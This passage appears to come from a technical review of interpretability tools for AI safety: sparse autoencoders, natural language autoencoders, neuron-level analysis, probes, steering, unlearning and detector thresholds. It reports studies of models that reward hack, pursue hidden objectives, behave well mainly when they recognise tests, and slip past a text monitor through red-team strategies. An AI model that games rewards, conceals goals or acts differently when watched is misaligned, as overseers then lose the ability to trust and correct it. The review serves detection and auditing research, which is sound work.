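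The researchers didn't have to think of a toxic persona in advance, which is an advantage over using a linear probe. But they already knew that the model misbehaved and had an earlier version to compare it with, so the SAE helped them find a cause of a known problem rather than discover an unsuspected one.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument. Nanda similarly considers discovery and hypothesis generation the main successes of SAEs. Marks thinks that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding unexpected problems, and that most of it lies where good labels are unavailable.

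These uses require less of a dictionary than some people had hoped it would provide. Marks describes an earlier plan, "enumerative safety", which requires an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. Someone with that aim should be disappointed by SAEs. But an incomplete dictionary can still be useful for generating hypotheses, as long as someone checks them.

### Activations described in words

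Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, now compete with SAEs at generating hypotheses. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction, which means lowering the average of

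$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the second part. This is the same squared error that SAEs minimise, but with a text in place of a list of active features. The NLAs in the study reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this error makes the texts readable, so the researchers first trained the first part to write summaries, and a penalty during later training kept its language close to ordinary prose.

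An investigator can read a natural language autoencoder's output directly. But trained researchers still have to interpret an SAE's output, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges.

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLA texts helped researchers find a fault in the training data. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the model started its answer, the NLA texts repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of that language. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the hypothesis without relying on the NLA.

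NLAs also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a specific historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the passage, but claims about the model's beliefs are much harder to check.

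They faced this difficulty when they used NLAs to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the NLA's text for any of those tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this suspicion in its own words.

Since nobody can observe the model's suspicion directly, the researchers varied conditions that should affect it. Measured awareness was lower on real user traffic than on most tests, tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic, and rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from awareness. This is good evidence that the measure responds to the right thing, but the percentages mean little. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA texts mentioned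 awareness less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. So the model may be aware even when the NLA texts don't mention it.

### The hidden-objective audit again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the hidden-objective audit with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This time, they trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text without the invented documents. An AI agent investigated the model with different combinations of tools, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model biases.

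Agents with an NLA could find the hidden goal without access to the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. It had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias.

The two tools started with different information. The NLA began as a copy of the model it was auditing, so it inherited what that model had learned from the invented documents. The SAE started from random weights and was trained only on generic text. The comparison is realistic, because an auditor could set up both tools this way, but it is better evidence of what an SAE can learn from generic text than of how well features present information.

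The NLA added nothing when the agent could search just the early training data, where the agent usually found the invented documents almost immediately. An NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. Even the successful NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual habits agents found.

NLAs also take a lot of compute, since describing a single activation means generating up to several hundred tokens. An SAE encoder needs little more than one matrix multiplication. A team could therefore run SAE features or probes on everything a model writes and use an NLA only on the flagged responses.

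### Neurons without a dictionary

Another group of studies questions whether researchers need a learned dictionary at all. Much of a language model's computation happens in layers called MLPs, and the neurons studied here are the units inside them. Leaving out any constant term, the output of an MLP layer is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i(x)\,w_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the fixed direction that it adds to the residual stream. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact. There are no random seeds, dead features or reconstruction errors to worry about, and no one has to choose a width or an L0. The traditional objection is that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be readable.

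*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more MLP neurons than SAE features.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is much newer than the models in most SAE research. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mainly on strong activations. Most neurons had one main role. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

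Random text makes this an easy test, because a description of a "Colorado" neuron only has to separate passages about Colorado from passages about everything else. Random text makes SAE features look better than they are for the same reason. In a more demanding test, a language model wrote text intended to activate a given neuron, and the results activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

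*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two things that seem unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

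Such findings challenge the theory of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples, one of which was an image model whose neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. When he retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He also estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately. He presents this figure as preliminary and says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

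If most neurons have one main role, models scatter unrelated concepts across them less freely than many researchers had assumed. This is weaker evidence against crowding in the residual stream, because neurons can be readable even if the stream is crowded. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons that write into a stream of only 768 dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Methods that read the stream itself, including most SAEs and linear probes, still have to separate overlapping directions.

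In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as safety tools. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. SAE features have a similar record. Comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. This comparison is simpler with neurons than with SAE features, because training an SAE on a different model can change the features themselves.

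A neuron labelled "deception" could miss some kinds of lies, just as an SAE feature can. But if neurons are readable, it is harder to justify training a dictionary unless it does something that neurons can't.

### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, applied linear probes to a newer safety problem, reward hacking, in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). A model reward hacks when it satisfies the measure of success without doing what people wanted, for example by finding the answers to a test. Goodfire studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. It counted a wide range of conduct as reward hacking, including copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

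The researchers found a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple invented code examples, the same method that gives the refusal direction. They then checked which ordinary web texts lay furthest along it. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in real use. Another described an image model that hid information to cheat at its task. Neither text resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a style of code.

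By itself, this would only show that the direction responds to texts about cheating. The probes provided stronger evidence by detecting reward hacking while the models worked, including cases missed by a language model that read the models' written reasoning. They also generalised well beyond their training data.

The method needs a few examples of the behaviour but no dictionary. Reward hacking was unusually easy to collect and test because it occurred in at least half of the attempts. Other kinds of misconduct are rarer, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem.

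### How laboratories use SAEs now

The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that did most to popularise SAEs, has changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

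Lindsey gives two main reasons. First, newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Reading what models write may therefore catch fewer problems. Second, AI systems have caused real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems, and investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did. Neither catching problems nor investigating incidents requires a complete dictionary of a model's concepts.

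SAEs are still useful for auditing. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in 2025, Anthropic looked for features whose activity on prompts designed to test for misbehaviour had increased during training. Some concerned fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was learning to recognise tests. Suppressing such features made it misbehave more often in some tests, so its good results may have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this investigation, as an example of work that had influenced his team's change of direction.

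Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE features to check an explanation of Opus 4.6's behavior that NLA texts had suggested. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers tested this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active while the model read the problem, influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output.

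Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work from June on SAEs that represent whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. These SAEs could suit audits better than current ones, since lying about completed work or cheating on a task usually takes more than one token.

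## Dictionary features as a means of changing behaviour

A safety team that has found a feature for a type of misbehaviour may want to turn it down as well as monitor it. The team can do this by changing the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers use the same operation to test whether a feature affects a behaviour, since seeing the behaviour change when they change the feature is stronger evidence than seeing the two occur together.

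### Three interventions and the error term

Let $x$ be the activation for one token, $z_f$ the value of feature $f$ on it, and $d_f$ the feature's decoder direction. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the direction and doesn't need the encoder at all:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_f$$

Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value $c$, whatever value the encoder computed, and decodes the altered code:

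$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

Ablation is clamping with $c = 0$. The trouble with this formula is that it starts from the reconstruction. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the SAE missed, then

$$x' = x - e + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

The researcher meant to change one feature but has also deleted everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. That is a lot to delete. At an explained variance of 0.80, the error's typical length is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45%, of the activation's typical distance from the average. Adding the error back solves the problem:

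$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - z_f)\,d_f + e = x + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

The activation now moves along only one direction, and ablating an inactive feature leaves it unchanged. Clamping a feature becomes the same as adding its direction with a strength that varies from token to token.

Some studies don't add the reconstruction error back, which can distort their results. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four small models facts about invented authors, then tried to make them forget one author at a time by suppressing the features most specific to that author. They divided the rise in loss on the author to forget by the rise in loss on the authors to keep. When they widened the dictionary from about 4,000 to 64,000 features, this ratio rose from 3.08 to 6.06 on Llama 3.2 1B but fell from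 2.34 to 2.03 on GPT-2 small. They suggest that wider dictionaries separate the two sets of facts better in larger models.

However, they compared the intact model with one running on an altered reconstruction, so both measured loss increases include the loss added by the SAE's reconstruction itself. Suppose the suppression raises the loss by 0.60 on the author to be forgotten and by 0.06 on the others, a ratio of 10. If the reconstruction adds 0.20 to both, the measured ratio is 3.1. If a wider dictionary reduces that added loss to 0.05, the measured ratio rises to 5.9, although the features are no more selective. A comparison with the unaltered reconstruction would separate the effect of suppression from that of reconstruction.

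### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE steering with ordinary ways of controlling a model. They took 500 feature descriptions from Neuronpedia for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They then tried to make the chat versions of these models work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

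$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so a model gets no credit for just repeating the concept's name. For each steering method and concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and reported the score on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods detect the concept in text.

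| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

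SAE features were worse at changing behaviour than a difference of means, which needs only the average activations on 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it. Prompting worked far better than either method.

Good detection did not lead to good steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features. Using labelled examples to pick a better SAE feature for each concept improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A direction can separate two kinds of text even if the model's later layers don't respond to it.

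Prompting is a strong baseline for this task because chat models are trained to follow instructions. A safety team may also want a form of control that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor feature descriptions explain part of the SAEs' low score.

### Choosing features by their effect

Most feature descriptions are based on the text that makes a feature fire, which may have little to do with what the feature does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately in Gemma 2 models. They first listed the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most favours when projected straight onto the model's vocabulary. A feature has a high input score if it fires on those tokens. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplified the feature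 strongly:

$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ is that token's rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, and features in late layers had high output scores. One early feature fired on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature for hair had a low input score and a high output score, and at moderate strength it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

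The researchers then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with high output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the AxBench figures, but the gain over their own run without selection is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Most of the layer 31 improvement over AxBench was present before any selection, which they suggest is due to different instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed the test, while the rival methods had to steer towards all of them. A good average over the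 remaining concepts does not help if the only deception feature fails.

The output score also suits concepts that have their own vocabulary. A feature that promotes words such as "lie" and "deceive" would score well, but it might make a model talk about lying rather than lie. For a behaviour like deception, a team would have to measure the feature's effect on the behaviour itself.

Better descriptions may give much of the same gain. *Steering LLMs?* matched features to the topic tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the strength for each feature. The best results were close to LoRA's AxBench score but below prompting, and adding a cutoff on the output score helped only modestly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Features whose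 directions resemble a linear probe's can work about as well, so when the dictionary has split a concept across several features, a team may get better results by including several of them.

### Do readable dictionaries steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to find out. They used three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five SAE designs and six L0s from about 50 to 820, all with about 16,000 features. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and steering with the AxBench score on 100 features from each SAE. To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's $\tau$, which without ties is

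$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of 50) and disappeared at L0s of 520 and 820.

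The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token:

$$\Delta C = \log p^{\max}_{\text{unsteered}} - \log p^{\max}_{\text{steered}}$$

where $p^{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest token. They favoured features with a large change in either direction. The measure ignores what the feature is supposed to mean.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
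|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an improvement of 52.52% over the output score. That figure is the difference, in percentage points, between their method's average gain over no selection (about 128%) and the output score's (about 75%). Compared directly with the output score, their method scores 41%, 37% and 13% higher, an average of 30%. Some of this improvement may be luck, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

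After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper reports that it can become negative, but none of the negative values was statistically significant, and TopK SAEs still had a clear positive correlation of 0.47. Keeping the best group for each SAE also adds noise, which would weaken any real relationship. The study compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show that a readable feature steers worse than an unreadable one in the same dictionary. But it is good evidence against using interpretability scores to choose a dictionary for control.

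### The cost of steering refusal

AxBench checks whether a steered answer is fluent and relevant, but not whether steering makes the model worse at other things. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) tested for this side effect in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They collected fewer than 100 candidate features that fired while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then amplified candidates on 250 sample prompts and kept the feature that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

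| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | Safety prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

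At the higher setting, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests, but it also refused most of the harmless ones and lost about half its accuracy on both ability tests. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU. When a prompt told the model to consider safety first, it stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, but the prompt was much less effective against single harmful requests.

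The researchers added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that error can't explain the damage. Refusals can't explain it either, since the researchers found none among the answers to the ability tests. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, the losses were equal or greater, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from strong steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

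Llama 3.1 8B showed a milder version of the same pattern. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 60% to 80%, and its MMLU score fell from 68% to 59%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt. This would leave most ordinary requests unsteered, but steering would not protect against harmful prompts that the classifier missed.

### Suppressing dangerous knowledge

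Turning features down has similar problems. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models fail multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the researchers intervened on a feature that fires on text about natural selection. When they ablated it, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability. Setting it to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15 the probability of the right answer began to fall, and by −20 the model gave one particular wrong answer with over 99% probability. The feature's highest activation on the biology text was about 11, so switching the answer took a negative value nearly twice that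 size.

The model apparently didn't need this feature to answer the question, but a strong push in the opposite direction still disrupted the answer. The confident wrong answer also doesn't look like forgetting, since a model without the knowledge should guess. The knowledge remains in the weights, and removing the intervention restores access to it.

Suppressing 10 or more SAE features at once lowered scores on hazardous questions about as much as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method. Suppressing features did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but apparently less to the prediction of ordinary web text.

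Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the direction mattered. They used the original features to determine when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. This worked much less well than the original directions on Gemma 2 2B, but just as well on the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the biology features seem to have acted as detectors that triggered a disruption, and almost any disruption would have worked. Without this control, the researchers could easily have concluded that they had subtracted biological knowledge from the model.

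### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known safety use of such interventions was diagnostic. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers tested whether the model behaved well in tests only because it recognised them. They suppressed directions that might represent this recognition and watched for misbehaviour.

Ten of the 14 directions came from SAEs, including four features whose activity on such tests had risen during training. Their labels included "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four directions were differences between the model's activations on two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". As a control, the researchers steered along ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the selected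 ones.

The main test had 100 prompts, each giving the model a chance to do something like delete evidence against itself. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually 1% to 5% of the time and at most 8% or 9%. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour.

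The effect depended heavily on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive. In longer simulated conversations, the directions that increased several kinds of misconduct included the "Fake or suspicious content" feature and the fictional-versus-real difference, so the simple directions were useful too.

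The random control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have caused the misbehaviour. The control is weaker for the four prompt differences, because the researchers matched the random features in length to the SAE features but not to those differences. Another limitation is that they chose steering strengths by hand to get visible effects without garbled text.

Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, which is a reasonable interpretation. Another is that suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" makes the model less suspicious of everything, including harmful instructions. The misconduct in the long conversations was mostly passive compliance, which fits both interpretations. Anthropic also notes that the directions may partly encode good conduct itself, or that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

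They also looked for the same link without steering, in 1,000 responses from the earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore explain little of the ordinary variation in the model's behaviour. The 8% and 9% figures are also not estimates of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because suppressing a direction is not the same as making the model believe a situation is real. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

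### What an intervention shows

Let $B(x)$ be some measure of behaviour, such as the probability of a lie. Steering measures the first of these quantities, while the feature's ordinary contribution is the second:

$$B(x + \alpha\,d_f) - B(x) \qquad\qquad B(x) - B(x - z_f\,d_f)$$

If behaviour changed in proportion to the push, a feature's ordinary contribution could be calculated from its steering effect, and vice versa. In the bat question, the ordinary contribution was about zero, yet a large negative push reversed the answer. A steering effect proves that the direction influences the behaviour at that strength, but not that the model normally relies on the feature. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature "mediates" refusal if changing it reliably changes refusals, and note that the feature may have several meanings and that other features may serve the same function.

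An effect on behaviour doesn't confirm the feature's label either. Suppose turning down a "deception" feature halves the number of lies in a model's answers. The feature might actually control answer length, and shorter answers contain fewer statements that could be lies.

The evidence from steering is much stronger with four controls:

- Random directions of equal length, applied to the same tokens. Ten random directions with no effect leave open the possibility that as many as 26% of all such directions would have one (at 95% confidence), and it takes about 60 to bring that below 5%. A good score on a standard editing test is no substitute, because partly frozen dictionaries have matched trained ones there.
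- A dose curve, which reports both the behaviour and the damage at strengths from ablation through the feature's natural range and beyond. A single strength can also hide a real effect. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), between 2.7% and 46% of features in a 9-billion-parameter model, depending on the layer, didn't respond at any strength tested, even though the researchers had already discarded those with almost no effect on the output.
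- A difference-of-means direction from the same labelled examples, with its strength tuned just as carefully. The fairest comparison is at equal damage to other abilities. If the simple direction does as well, the result supports steering but not the need for an SAE.
- Tests of unrelated abilities, including knowledge, mathematics and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. RAVEL checks only related facts, and fluent text is little reassurance, since Phi-3 Mini remained coherent while its MMLU score fell by almost half.

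## Quality thresholds for each kind of safety claim

No laboratory, standards body or regulator seems to have set a numerical quality threshold for SAEs. The main papers on evaluating SAEs don't cite one, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that standards for good interpretability experiments are still developing and not widely agreed on. These papers are good evidence about what researchers use, but weaker evidence about regulators and standards bodies, which could have published a requirement that researchers haven't noticed.

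The nearest thing to a numerical rule appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, where Roger Grosse sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. The sketch relies on "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* quotes its rule that if these features fire "more than a handful of times" in use, the company withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. The rule limits how often the features may fire but doesn't specify how good the dictionary has to be. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about the sketch (ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk), notes that it is not an official plan and that Grosse thinks none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

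### Two proposals without a pass mark

Korznikov and colleagues end their paper on random controls with a minimal protocol for anyone who claims that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

1. Train the three partly frozen controls alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Run all four on every test that supports the claim.
3. Repeat with several seeds where possible.
4. Read the gap on each test separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

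Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so four SAEs with three seeds each would take about 144 GPU-hours, which is within most safety teams' compute budgets. The protocol doesn't specify how large a gap is enough, but a sensible minimum is the smallest reliable difference for each test. A team should also add its own labelled cases, since beating the controls at recognising professions is weak evidence that an SAE can recognise lies.

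In Zhang and Wang's Atomic Interpretable Unit framework, a dictionary's features should provide the units in which people can state an explanation. They derive five conditions from this aim and measure each with a proxy.

| Condition | Measure |
|---|---|
| No duplicates | How many pairs of features have decoder directions with a similarity of at least 0.7, especially among the features that contribute most activation |
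| Completeness | Squared reconstruction error |
| One concept per feature | How often a language model, given a feature's description, ranks three passages correctly by how strongly the feature fires |
| No dead features | The share of features that fire less often than a cutoff |
| Sparsity | The average number of active features, and the number that supply 75% or 95% of the total activation |

The ranking test works better than asking only whether a feature fires. In a trial on artificial data, Zhang and Wang compared each correct description with one that swapped the feature's strong and moderate activations. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. On real SAEs, the rankings were exactly right a little over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

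The measure of completeness is much weaker, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing over 90% of known concepts. Zhang and Wang set no threshold for any of their five conditions, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient for causal use. A dictionary could meet all five and still contain a deception feature that fails to activate on most lies.

### Why a single cutoff fails

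If a regulator required an explained variance of at least 0.80, an L0 of at most 100 and no more than 5% dead features, each requirement would let through bad dictionaries or exclude good ones.

An SAE can meet the explained-variance requirement while erasing a behaviour that occurs on one token in 100,000, because losing something so rare hardly changes explained variance. The L0 limit would exclude the range in which features on Gemma-2-2B seem least mixed. The limit on dead features would not exclude SAEs whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. Korznikov and colleagues found 0.1% dead features in their trained SAEs, 0.5% with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder.

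One good argument for a cutoff on loss recovered is that Zhang and Wang found it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with RAVEL, the causal editing test, on Gemma-2-2B. Loss recovered might therefore be a way to screen SAEs for editing with little compute. But a higher L0 tends to improve both scores, which may explain much of the correlation. Even a combination of loss recovered and interpretability had a correlation of only 0.26 with performance at probing with a few features, so the same cutoff would be a poor guide to detection.

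Feature matching has a similar weakness. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on a toy model with known concepts. In a good SAE, deleting a feature affected its concept more selectively when the two were more similar, with a correlation of 0.86. In a poor SAE, the correlation was 0.47. Each figure comes from about 20 features, but together they suggest that similarity is least reliable as a measure in poor SAEs, which are the most important to catch.

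Cutoffs can still be useful for rejecting SAEs. For example, a team can discard an SAE in which 90% of features are dead without needing labelled examples of lies. But accepting an SAE for safety work requires evidence about the particular safety claim.

### Detection

Lan and colleagues ask researchers who claim that a feature represents a concept to check its recall. They don't specify how many cases to use, but standard statistics give an answer. If the true recall is $r$, a detector catches all of $n$ independent cases with probability $r^n$. To support a recall of at least $r$ with 95% confidence, a detector with no misses needs

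$$r^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

For a recall of 95%, this gives 59 cases. The number rises quickly if the detector misses any.

| Recall to support | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to fix the feature and its threshold before looking at these cases. The cases also have to be independent. If a team writes six scenarios and generates ten lies from each, the 60 transcripts may provide little more evidence than six independent cases, and catching six out of six supports a claim of only 61% recall. Absorption can also make the feature miss one whole kind of lie, so each kind needs its own 59 cases, and a claim about five kinds needs 295.

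High recall in one setting may not carry over to another. Anthropic tested a monitor for its model Claude Mythos Preview in which another language model reads the prompts and replies. The monitor flagged every transcript in a set of synthetic examples of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy devised by a human tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This monitor reads text rather than SAE features, but nothing suggests that features would be harder to evade. At least some test cases should therefore come from people trying to beat the detector.

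False alarms matter as much as misses when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad sessions but also fires on 1% of honest ones. In a million sessions, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. With $\pi$ for the share of bad sessions, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

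$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

For half the alarms to be right, the detector can fire on only about one honest session in 11,000. Showing that it meets this standard takes about 33,000 honest sessions without a false alarm. Grosse's rule is much stricter. If "a handful" means five firings in a million honest sessions, the false-positive rate has to be 2,000 times lower than 1%.

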